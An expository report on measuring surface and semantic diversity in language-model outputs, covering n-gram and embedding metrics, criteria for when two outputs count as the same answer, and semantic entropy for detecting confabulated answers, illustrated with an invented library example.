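# Semantic and Surface Diversity Among Language-Model Outputs: When Different Texts Are the Same Answer

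## Ten outputs, fewer answers: the background

A language model is a program that continues text, and it can answer the same prompt many times in different words. Output diversity is the degree to which those answers differ. Its two main kinds are surface diversity, which is variation in wording, syntax, layout or length, and semantic diversity, which is variation in what the outputs say or propose. A model can easily produce surface diversity without semantic diversity. For example, it might write ten emails that have no sentence in common but all ask for the same refund.

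The difference between semantic and surface diversity matters most when someone has to choose among outputs. In this report, the candidate set is the outputs that a model gives to one prompt, and the chooser is the person or program that picks one of them. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for wanting variety, which is that diverse options let people consider several perspectives before they select one. A paraphrase takes time to read without adding a perspective, and a list that repeats one proposal in five wordings can be mistaken for a broad search.

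### Why one prompt yields many texts

A language model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) sets this out for an early generation of chatbots. Sampling means drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability, adding it to the text and repeating. Two runs on the same prompt diverge at the first token where the draws differ, and every later probability depends on the text so far.

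Two settings control how far sampling departs from the most likely token. Temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one flattens the distribution. Peeperkorn and colleagues say that raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more diverse output, but that it lowers quality. Nucleus sampling excludes the least likely tokens by drawing only from the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95.

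This procedure works on words rather than proposals. Suppose that "Open", "Extend", "Keep" and "Close" each have a 15 per cent chance of being the first word of a reply, and that all four lead to advice about longer opening hours. The model then gives that advice 60 per cent of the time, in varied wording, even though no first word has more than a 15 per cent chance.

Li and colleagues give an early example. Their model's four top-ranked replies to "what is your name" included "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." Adding a technique meant to vary the replies raised lexical diversity but not semantic diversity, and their example is the pair "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

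### A library and its ten proposals

An invented example will serve from here on. A small library asks a model how to raise attendance and gets ten proposals:

1. Open later in the evening.
2. Keep the doors open past dinner.
3. Extend the evening hours.
4. Close later at night.
5. Lengthen opening times into the evening.
6. Stay open until nine on Thursdays.
7. Start a story hour for children.
8. Offer children an hour of stories.
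9. Open a homework club in the afternoon.
10. Abolish late fines.

Although a program that compares character strings counts all ten outputs as different, a librarian finds fewer different answers among them. The number depends on what she counts as a repetition.

| Two outputs count as the same when they share | Groups | Sizes | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact proposal | later evenings; story hour; Thursdays until nine; homework club; no late fines | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
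| the main proposal | later evenings, Thursdays included; story hour; homework club; no late fines | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| the kind of measure | opening hours; activities for children; charges | 6, 3, 1 | 3 |

None of the three rows contains a mistake. The Thursday proposal names a day and a closing time, which matter a lot to whoever draws up the staff rota but hardly at all to a board deciding whether to change the opening hours. The criterion therefore has to depend on how someone will use the list.

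Software that sorts outputs this way mostly uses embeddings or entailment, and it often summarises the result with entropy. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts lie close together. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), for instance, represents each response by 1,536 numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Because similarity is a matter of degree, someone still has to decide how similar two proposals must be to count as the same.

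One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. If a library that used to close earlier now stays open until nine on Thursdays, it stays open later at least one evening a week. The entailment doesn't hold in reverse, because a library can extend its evening hours without changing Thursdays. A test that requires entailment in both directions therefore separates proposal 6 from the first five, as in the top row of the table.

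Entropy measures how evenly a set spreads over its categories. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is each category's share and the sum runs over all categories. If ten outputs all fall into one category, H is 0, and if each falls into a different one, H is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. What H measures depends on how the categories are defined. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* applies the formula to the tokens in a model's responses, which gives a measure of vocabulary. When applied to the groups in the table, the formula measures the spread over answers, and the exponential of H is one way to state an effective number of options.

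### Measures of wording

The oldest automatic measures of diversity in common use ignore meaning and count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n, introduced by Li and colleagues, pools the outputs and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams. A value of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice.

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set repeat each other's wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how much of one text's wording recurs in a reference text. As *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes it, BLEU takes the share of matching n-grams at several lengths, caps the credit for repeated words, combines the shares in a geometric mean and penalises texts that are too short. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) applied BLEU to a model's own output. They scored each generated sentence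 using the others as references, then averaged the scores, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity. They wanted to detect models that had come to generate only a few near-identical sentences, and self-BLEU does detect verbatim repetition.

Paraphrase is another matter, as two sentences at a time from the library's list are enough to show. (Self-BLEU here uses single words and word pairs.)

| Pair | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU |
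|---|---|---|
| "Open later in the evening", twice | 5/10 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "Open later in the evening" and "Keep the doors open past dinner" | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0.00 |
| "Open later in the evening" and "Open a homework club in the afternoon" | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.26 |

Rewording the proposal raises distinct-1 from 0.50 to 0.82. Worse, both measures rate the paraphrase as more diverse than a new idea, the homework club, because the latter reuses "open", "in" and "the". These three pairs show that the ranking can be reversed, but they were chosen to illustrate this and are not evidence about averages.

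Distinct-n has a second fault, which concerns length. Any writer runs out of new words, so the ratio falls as the text grows. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists met the same problem decades earlier, when they used the ratio to study the speech of children with communication disorders. Their remedy, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct or EAD, replaces the total in the denominator with the number of different tokens that a random draw of the same length would contain. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the outputs contain C tokens in all, the chance that a given token never turns up in C uniform draws is ((V − 1)/V)^C. Hence, with N for the number of different tokens observed:

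EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Liu and colleagues recommend a vocabulary size of 30,522 for comparisons. With that vocabulary, a random draw of 1,000 tokens would contain about 984 different ones, and a draw of 10,000 about 8,527. The paraphrased pair has only eleven words, so the correction is too small to show, and its EAD is also 0.82.

Across ten dialogue systems, EAD agreed with human raters somewhat better than distinct-1 did. Its linear correlation with their scores was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for distinct-1. But the raters were asked to score lexical diversity, so the experiment supports EAD as a better measure of wording and did not test whether it tracks meaning. All of these measures remain in use. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, computes distinct-n, EAD and self-BLEU over ten outputs per prompt.

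### How well wording tracks content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran an early test of diversity metrics against human judgment. They produced sets of responses with controlled levels of diversity, then measured how well each metric, or a panel of human raters, recovered those levels. They report rank correlations, where 0 means no relation.

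In one experiment, Tevet and Berant varied a language model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct-n correlated strongly with temperature on three tasks, at 0.76 for ending a story, 0.89 for replying to a comment and 0.91 for completing a three-word prompt. Human ratings of diversity correlated less strongly, at 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79. Tevet and Berant took this as a hint that temperature mostly changes the surface of the text. It is only a hint, and it comes from models of the GPT-2 generation, whose story endings went from "It was a fire" four times out of five at a low temperature to near-gibberish at a high one.

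The other experiment has held up better because people wrote the responses. Crowdworkers wrote five answers to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. In one low-diversity set, the answers to a question about the first twenty minutes of something are "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three similar replies. Distinct-n's correlations with the diversity setting were only 0.57, 0.34 and 0.33 on the three tasks, compared with 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68 for an embedding-based measure and 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78 for human raters. Because the setting was only ever high or low, even a measure that perfectly separated the two kinds of set would score only about 0.87, so the raters were close to the maximum on the story task.

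*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, ACL 2025) reports a larger comparison. It tested twelve metrics on a task in which a model must write plausible sentences from given concepts, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". Zhang and colleagues measured how often each metric agreed with GPT-4o, a language model that served as judge, about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. On the main dataset, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 48 to 53 per cent of the time, distinct-4 62 to 69 per cent, and the embedding-based measures 72 to 81 per cent.

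The gap between n-gram and embedding measures is smaller on well-formed text. Many of the sets consisted of nonsense or of sentences with shuffled words, which n-gram measures score as diverse. On such sets from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU over three-word runs agreed with the judge 27.6 per cent of the time. On well-formed sets from the same model, it agreed 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for average cosine similarity and 80.2 per cent for the best embedding measures. A second dataset, in which models explain why a statement makes no sense, showed practically no gap. Current models rarely produce nonsense, so the figures for well-formed text are the relevant ones for a chooser.

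Measures of wording probably did so badly in the crowdworkers' test because the crowdworkers were told to change the words. A model's ordinary paraphrases keep many of the same words, which n-gram measures can detect. The GPT-4o judge is also a weak point. It agreed with human annotators on 80.6 per cent of a sample of 70 pairs, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can also move sharply in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 outputs per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On prompts for short stories, diversity of wording, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the version trained to reason before answering,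 while the average cosine distance between the stories' embeddings (1 minus the similarity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by EAD alone, post-training more than tripled the variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that raw models often lapse into repetitive text on this kind of task, so repetition within single stories may explain part of the low starting EAD, but it does not explain the fall in embedding distance.

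*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), from the San Francisco company Slashy, collected 19,928 outputs from eighteen recent models on 112 writing tasks, with up to ten samples per model and task. It measured vocabulary richness with MTLD, roughly the average length of text before the ratio of different words to total words drops below a fixed threshold. Every model scored higher than the matching human corpus in all four domains (email, essays, social posts and workplace chat), a total of 72 comparisons.

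Length may account for some of that, because the gap is widest where the human texts are shortest, and MTLD cannot score a message of fewer than 20 tokens. Email gives the fairest comparison because the human and model texts are similar in length. The models' emails scored from 107.3 to 149.8, and the human emails scored 101.5. The human emails came from Enron employees, who were not answering the same prompts, so the result shows only how the models differ from one old collection of business writing.

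The same models repeated themselves across samples. Roongta and colleagues measured how often a model's ten attempts at a task began with the same five words, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large, or about three and about nine identical openings in ten. Mistral Large was in the middle of the field for vocabulary. Greetings explain little of its repetition, because it still scored 90.0 after the researchers removed salutations and headings. But the score only measures the wording of openings. Ten emails that begin alike may go on to make different offers, and an exact match on five words misses openings that a model has rephrased.

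## What makes two outputs the same answer

Ten emails with the same opening could count as ten offers or as one, depending on what counts as the same offer, and no measure of wording can settle that. Researchers have used at least five criteria for sameness: the same string, meaning, value to the user, method and action. For many ordinary pairs of outputs, two of these criteria give opposite results.

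### Five criteria

The strictest criterion counts two outputs as the same answer only if they consist of the same characters in the same order. Programs that check question-answering systems against a list of correct answers have long used this criterion, called exact match. It counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two answers. Giving partial credit for shared words doesn't help much. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a common overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. For a question about typical weather in Southern California, the wrong answer "rain" scores 0.67 against the correct "infrequent rain". For a question about rising seas, "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same quantity.

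*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) compares outputs by meaning. Two outputs are the same answer if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris." on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the longer sentence entails it in return. The two therefore count as one answer, although exact match would count them as two. But mutual entailment fails whenever one output makes a claim that the other lacks, even a trivial one. "Start a story hour for children" and "Start a story hour for children, as many libraries do" are two answers under this test, because only the second says anything about other libraries.

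A librarian looking for ideas would call that a repetition. Her criterion is functional equivalence. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, defines two outputs as different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, the two story-hour proposals are one answer. The definition can also separate outputs that mutual entailment would group together. A proposal in French and its exact English translation entail each other, but a librarian who reads only English would benefit from seeing the translation after the French version.

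In mathematics, people often care about how a solution works. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, say that two correct solutions to a problem take different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects: the techniques they use (algebra or geometry), the way they set the problem up (introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly) and the viewpoint they take (coordinates or reasoning from the figure itself). For example, one way to find how many divisors 196 has is to list them: 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196. Another is to write 196 as 2² × 7² and note that a divisor can contain zero, one or two 2s and zero, one or two 7s, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. These solutions are different under the method criterion, but they are functionally equivalent for somebody who only needs the number, because that person gains nothing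 from the second one.

The last criterion is whether two outputs lead to the same action. Both divisor solutions are the same answer by this criterion because they lead to writing down 9. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups multiple-choice responses that select the same option, whatever their reasoning. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, instructs a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug, drug class, diagnosis or management plan, even when the detail and the explanation differ.

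Under that instruction, the grouping also depends on how the action is described. The model is told to group answers that name the same class of drug and to separate answers that name different drugs, so the rules conflict for two drugs from one class. *Calibrated?* needs only a rough entropy over clinical meanings and points out that entropy doesn't require a uniquely correct clustering. A doctor who wants to count the available treatments has to resolve the conflict, because a prescription names one drug.

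### Where the criteria conflict

The wording differs in every pair below, so exact match would count two answers each time. A dash means the criterion does not clearly apply.

| Pair of outputs | Meaning | Value to the user | Method | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extend the evening hours" and "Stay open until nine on Thursdays" | different | depends on the user | – | different in detail |
| "Abolish late fines", once because they deter poor families and once because they cost more to collect than they bring in | different | depends on the user | different | same |
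| One story with two sets of character names | different | usually the same | – | – |
| A correct answer reached by algebra and by geometry | same result, different steps | depends on the user | different | same |
| A friendly and a firm email requesting one refund, for a user who asked for several tones | same | different | – | same request |

The first pair is awkward because sameness seems to run in only one direction. Bulian and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing question-answering systems' answers with reference answers written by people, and they deliberately made their relation asymmetric. In their definition, a second answer can replace a first if it contains at least as much relevant information and adds nothing misleading and not too much superfluous detail. When asked why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, one system gave the city's location within the border region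 of several big floral regions, while the reference answer was just "location". The system's answer can replace the reference answer, but not the other way around, because "location" alone leaves out the explanation.

Likewise, in the library example, the Thursday proposal adds something for a reader who has seen the general one, but the general one adds little for a reader who has seen the Thursday one. The definition in *NOVELTYBENCH* doesn't specify which output the user has already seen, so it doesn't settle whether the two are the same answer. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) has a language model label one answer as more fine-grained than the other, the two as equally fine-grained, or the two as not comparable. With such a label, a librarian could see that the Thursday proposal is a version of the general one, which a verdict of "same"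 or "different" would not show.

In the late fines example, the action criterion is right for a board that will take one vote, but not for the director who has to defend that vote. If fines turn out to be cheap to collect, the argument from cost fails but the argument from poverty still holds, so a second reason is worth reading even though it doesn't change the motion.

The renamed story comes from Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, who count two stories with the same plot but different character names as functionally equivalent. Under strict entailment the stories differ, because "Anna found the key" does not entail "Maria found the key". Functional equivalence seems the better guide for most readers, though not for a parent who wants her own child's name in a bedtime story.

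In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) distinguish eight kinds of task and define a meaningful difference between outputs separately for each. For a mathematical problem with a checkable solution, outputs differ meaningfully when they use different strategies, though the final answer should stay the same. For a question with many correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", they differ meaningfully when they name different countries. For creative writing, they differ meaningfully in creative elements such as plot, genre and setting.

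Jain and colleagues also include tone among the creative elements worth varying, while Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, in *NOVELTYBENCH*, class tone, style and length as surface differences of little use. For the refund emails, the paper's definition works better than its remark about tone. A user who asked for several tones and has seen the firm email would benefit from the friendly one, so by that definition the two emails are different answers.

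### Why "close enough" does not give a count

Counting answers requires groups that don't overlap. *Semantic Uncertainty* therefore starts from an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (every output is the same answer as itself), symmetric (if A is the same answer as B, then B is the same answer as A), and transitive (if A is the same answer as B and B is the same answer as C, then A is the same answer as C). *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) notes that such a relation is necessary and sufficient for dividing texts into disjoint clusters, which are called equivalence classes.

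Transitivity prevents the classes from overlapping. If output B is the same as both A and C, transitivity makes A the same as C, so all three belong to one class. Without transitivity, B could be the same as both A and C while A and C differ from each other, and no number of separate groups would be consistent with all three facts.

Sameness of wording and mutual entailment in logic are transitive relations, but closeness is not. Suppose three outputs propose closing the library at 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00, and the staff see no real difference between times half an hour or less apart. Then 8:00 is close enough to 8:30, and 8:30 to 9:00, but 8:00 is not close enough to 9:00.

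To count distinct answers, software needs a rule for grouping outputs. Under one rule, two outputs belong to the same group if a chain of close pairs connects them. Under another, the software goes through the outputs in order, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none is close enough. The table shows the results of both rules for the three closing times and for a longer list of seven proposals, one for every half-hour from 7:00 to 10:00.

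| Rule | Three closing times | Seven closing times |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of close pairs | 1 | 1 |
| First members, starting from the earliest time | 2 | 4 |
| First members, starting from 8:30 in the short list, and from 7:30 and then 9:00 in the long one | 1 | 3 |

The chain rule gives the same groups regardless of the order in which outputs are compared. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) adopts it because the language model it uses to judge similarity may give intransitive judgments. The rule's drawback shows in the long list, where closing at seven and closing at ten become one answer. Comparing each new output with a single member of each group avoids most of this drift, but the result then depends on which member is used. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses each group's most probable output and states that this assumes transitivity.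 Zhang, Diddee and colleagues pick a member at random. If the three closing times are processed from earliest to latest, their method produces one group half the time and two groups the other half.

If the staff sorted closing times by the hour, sameness would be transitive again, because each time would fall into exactly one slot. But 8:00 and 8:30 would then count as the same answer, while 8:30 and 9:00 would count as different answers, even though both pairs are 30 minutes apart.

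Failures of transitivity have two causes, and better software fixes only the first. Mutual entailment is transitive in principle, but a program that tests for it makes errors. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, found that the entailment models of that time did not perform consistently well on inferences that require transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their own test is slightly "soft", so the groups might depend on the order in which outputs are compared. They report no noticeable problem in practice, which is plausible for the short factual answers they studied.

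In the closing-time example, by contrast, every pairwise judgment is correct, but the judgments still don't determine how to group the outputs. Functional equivalence has the same problem. A reader may gain nothing useful from each small revision of a proposal after seeing the previous one, but gain a lot from the tenth after seeing only the first. Two researchers can therefore agree about every pair of outputs and still report different numbers of answers, unless they also agree on a rule for forming groups.

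### The argument that sameness depends on a purpose

The conflicts between criteria suggest a general argument:

1. Any two different texts agree in some respects and differ in others.
2. To count them as one answer is to ignore the respects in which they differ.
3. The texts themselves do not settle which differences to ignore.
4. What someone wants the answer for does settle it, or at least narrows it down.
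5. Therefore two texts are the same answer, or different answers, only relative to a purpose, and so is the number of answers in a candidate set.

The third premise is the most open to attack. An opponent can say that the language settles the matter, because some expressions are synonymous and others are not. The philosopher Nelson Goodman would have denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he held that no two different expressions have identical meanings, so synonymy can't be the test of a good definition. In his example from geometry, a point can be defined through certain classes of straight lines or through certain infinite sets of concentric spheres. The two definitions are not synonymous and pick out different objects, but each meets every requirement for a point in geometry.

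Goodman's claim about synonymy is contested. *A reconception of meaning* argues that his demonstration of it fails, but works within his proposal to replace sameness of meaning with likeness of meaning, which is a matter of degree and depends on the contexts in which one expression can substitute for another. The purpose argument doesn't depend on Goodman's claim. Even if perfect synonyms exist, "Paris" and "It's Paris, which also has good museums" are not among them, yet anyone who asked for the capital of France would call them the same answer. Synonymy is one possible criterion, and using it requires a separate justification.

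Work on question answering gives direct evidence for the third premise. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are the same answer when the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most. Bulian and colleagues note that the two would not be equivalent if the question were about schools. Such cases seem to be uncommon in their data, though. A classifier they trained to predict human judgments of equivalence was right 89.27 per cent of the time when it saw only the two answers and 90.70 per cent when it also saw the question. Both answers in each pair already addressed the same question about the same passage, which probably made seeing the question less useful.

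Sameness is still not arbitrary. Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. Half of them judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other half also saw the kind of difference that the researchers had assigned to the task. The majority verdicts of the two halves correlated at 0.90, so people who weren't given a criterion mostly inferred a suitable one from the prompt. Their rate of agreement with each other was 0.99 for questions with one correct answer and 0.74 for creative writing, each measured on only 15 pairs.

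### The reply from short factual questions

One reply to the argument, based on the high figure for one-answer questions, is that some questions already determine what counts as the same answer, so nobody has to supply a purpose. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) build on this idea in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They assume that all correct responses to one query belong to a single equivalence class, regardless of length or phrasing, and ask only whether two responses give the same fact for that question. "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." plainly do. Standard entailment models gave pairs like this an average similarity of just 0.29, but that shows a fault in the models rather than in the criterion.

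Human judgments support the reply. Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether a second answer was completely different from the reference and, if not, whether it would give the person asking at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Two randomly picked ratings of the same example agreed 92 per cent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84. The raters accepted 55 per cent of the pairs whose wording did not match. When Lee and colleagues asked annotators whether two mathematical solutions took the same approach, the annotators agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, even with a written definition. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the lower agreement about approach is consistent with the reply.

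A clear criterion also has practical value. Bulian and colleagues built lists of candidate answers just long enough to include a correct one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90 per cent, the lists needed 11.31 answers on average when only the original reference answers counted as correct, but 4.31 when answers that raters had judged equivalent also counted, because an acceptable answer then appeared nearer the top. At 99 per cent, the length fell only from 20 answers to 17.29.

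However, the reply applies to fewer cases than it seems to. If the question is when the Titanic sank, "1912" and "15 April 1912" are both correct, so they are one answer under Hoche and colleagues' assumption. Under mutual entailment they are two, and a judge of granularity would rank the second as more fine-grained. The difference matters in a chronology of that spring but not in a pub quiz. Even Jain and colleagues' example of a question with one verifiably correct answer, "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", has two correct answers, Mexico by population and Argentina by area.

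The purpose of a short factual question can be clear from its wording. Nearly everyone who asks for the capital of France, for example, wants the name of a city. Counts of distinct answers can therefore depend on purpose without all being a matter of taste. This doesn't refute the argument, because its fourth premise allows for purposes that can be inferred from the question. The purpose is much less clear from a request for ten ways to raise attendance, because the list could be for the staff rota or for the board.

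## Grouping by mutual entailment: the method behind semantic entropy

Software that groups ideas by meaning needs a criterion, and mutual entailment is a common one. Kuhn and colleagues built a grouping procedure on it for a different purpose, to detect factual answers that are probably wrong. If a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", only the wording varies. If it answers "Paris", then "Rome", then "London", the meaning varies too, and at least two of the answers are false. Semantic entropy measures the variation in meaning. It is the entropy of a model's distribution over meanings, after pooling the outputs that share a meaning.

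### Sorting the outputs

The procedure begins by sampling M outputs for one prompt. M is often ten, and Kuhn and colleagues found no significant benefit from sampling more.

A second, much smaller model then compares the outputs in pairs. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of the text classifier DeBERTa trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. Given two texts, it returns one of three labels: entailment if the second follows from the first, contradiction if the first rules the second out, and neutral otherwise. The program attaches the question to each text, runs the classifier, then swaps their order and runs it again. The two outputs count as one answer only if both runs return "entailment".

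To form groups, the program compares each output only with the first member of each existing group, as in the closing-time example. For the ten library proposals, this means checking 17 pairs instead of all 45, if the program follows the order of the original list and the classifier makes no mistakes. The shortcut is safe only if sameness is transitive.

Later work has mostly changed the classifier and kept the rule. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked for one of the same three labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, keeps the two-way test but uses a different entailment model. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses DeBERTa and compares each answer with one representative per group. For short answers,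 software sometimes skips the entailment model. *Anchor and Check* (2026) groups short texts by exact match after normalising them, but repeats two of its tests with an entailment model because exact match counts paraphrases as different answers.

### From groups to entropy

If the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. With x for the prompt, s for a text and c for a group of texts with one meaning:

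p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the texts s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Pooling the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would have been pooled and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

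Nobody can list every text a model might produce, so the sums run over the sample. The 2023 estimate is the plain average of −ln p(c | x) over the groups found, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For the Paris and London groups, that average is 1.20 rather than 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues instead weight each group by its probability, after rescaling the group probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling matters because they also replace each text's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't look improbable merely for being long. Without rescaling, two texts that each score 0.8 would give their group a "probability" of 1.6. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* averages over the sampled answers, repeats included. With nine Paris answers and one London, this gives 0.33 again.

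Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy, also from Farquhar and colleagues, needs only the texts. If n(c) of the M outputs fall into group c, then:

SE(x) = −Σ (n(c) / M) ln (n(c) / M)

Strict mutual entailment divides the library's ten proposals into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The group of five contributes −0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.35 to the semantic entropy, the pair contributes 0.32, and each single proposal contributes 0.23.

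| What counts as one answer | Group sizes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the exact string | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |
| mutual entailment | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 |
| mutual entailment, with Thursdays merged into later evenings | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 |

Most of the fall comes from pooling paraphrases, but the decision about the Thursday proposal alone changes the result by 0.27.

Using token probabilities instead of counts would change these figures a little. Suppose "Abolish late fines" is a stock phrase with twice the probability of each of the other nine texts. Its group then has a share of 2/11 instead of 1/10, and the entropy over the five groups is 1.41 instead of 1.36. The differences also seem small in real data. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, computed group shares both ways for five open models on four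 sets of questions. Switching from counts to token probabilities moved, on average, at most 5.3 per cent of the total between groups, and usually less than 3 per cent. A chooser who sees only the texts can therefore count them with little loss of accuracy.

### What the experiments found

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, using about 8,000 questions from each of two collections. CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer, and TriviaQA doesn't. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. These are the results for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters:

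| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 82.3% | 50.6% |
| Average number of groups in ten answers, when correct | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Average number of groups in ten answers, when wrong | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of length-corrected entropy without grouping | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of the number of groups | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Wrong answers did come with more meanings. The gain from grouping was modest, though, at two or three hundredths over ordinary entropy.

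Farquhar and colleagues reported a larger gain. They asked six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for full-sentence answers to questions from five collections, on trivia, biology, general knowledge, search queries and school arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question collection, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Asking the model to rate the truth of its own answer (0.698) and training a classifier on the model's internal state (0.687) did about as well as ungrouped entropy. Full sentences leave more room for paraphrase than one-word answers, which would help explain why grouping improved the score more here.

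That study targeted confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed gives a different claim. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, one model sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy can detect that kind of error. If a model repeats a common misconception in every sample, the entropy is zero, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help in that case.

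Newer tests have been less favourable. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they detected wrong answers from five instruction-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters. Semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh, while entropy without any grouping ranked third or fourth. The leading scores either allowed for meanings missing from the sample or used graded similarities instead of strict groups. The two studies differ in models, questions and entailment classifier, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the order. Evidently, though, grouping doesn't always improve on ordinary entropy.

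Post-training can also make a model's answers so similar that semantic entropy can't distinguish between questions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets common misconceptions. For 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. These questions all receive a score of zero, so the AUROC on them was 0.500. With Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, the share of single-group questions was 1.0 per cent before post-training and 28.5 per cent after it. Part of that difference may come from the classifier, which does badly on ill-formed text, because raw models produce more of it. A single group doesn't help detect errors, but it is useful to a chooser because it means that nine of the ten outputs add nothing.

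None of these experiments tested whether the number of groups is correct. AUROC depends only on whether wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so a classifier that found twice as many meanings as a person would on every question could do just as well as one that matched the person's count.

### Where the grouping goes wrong

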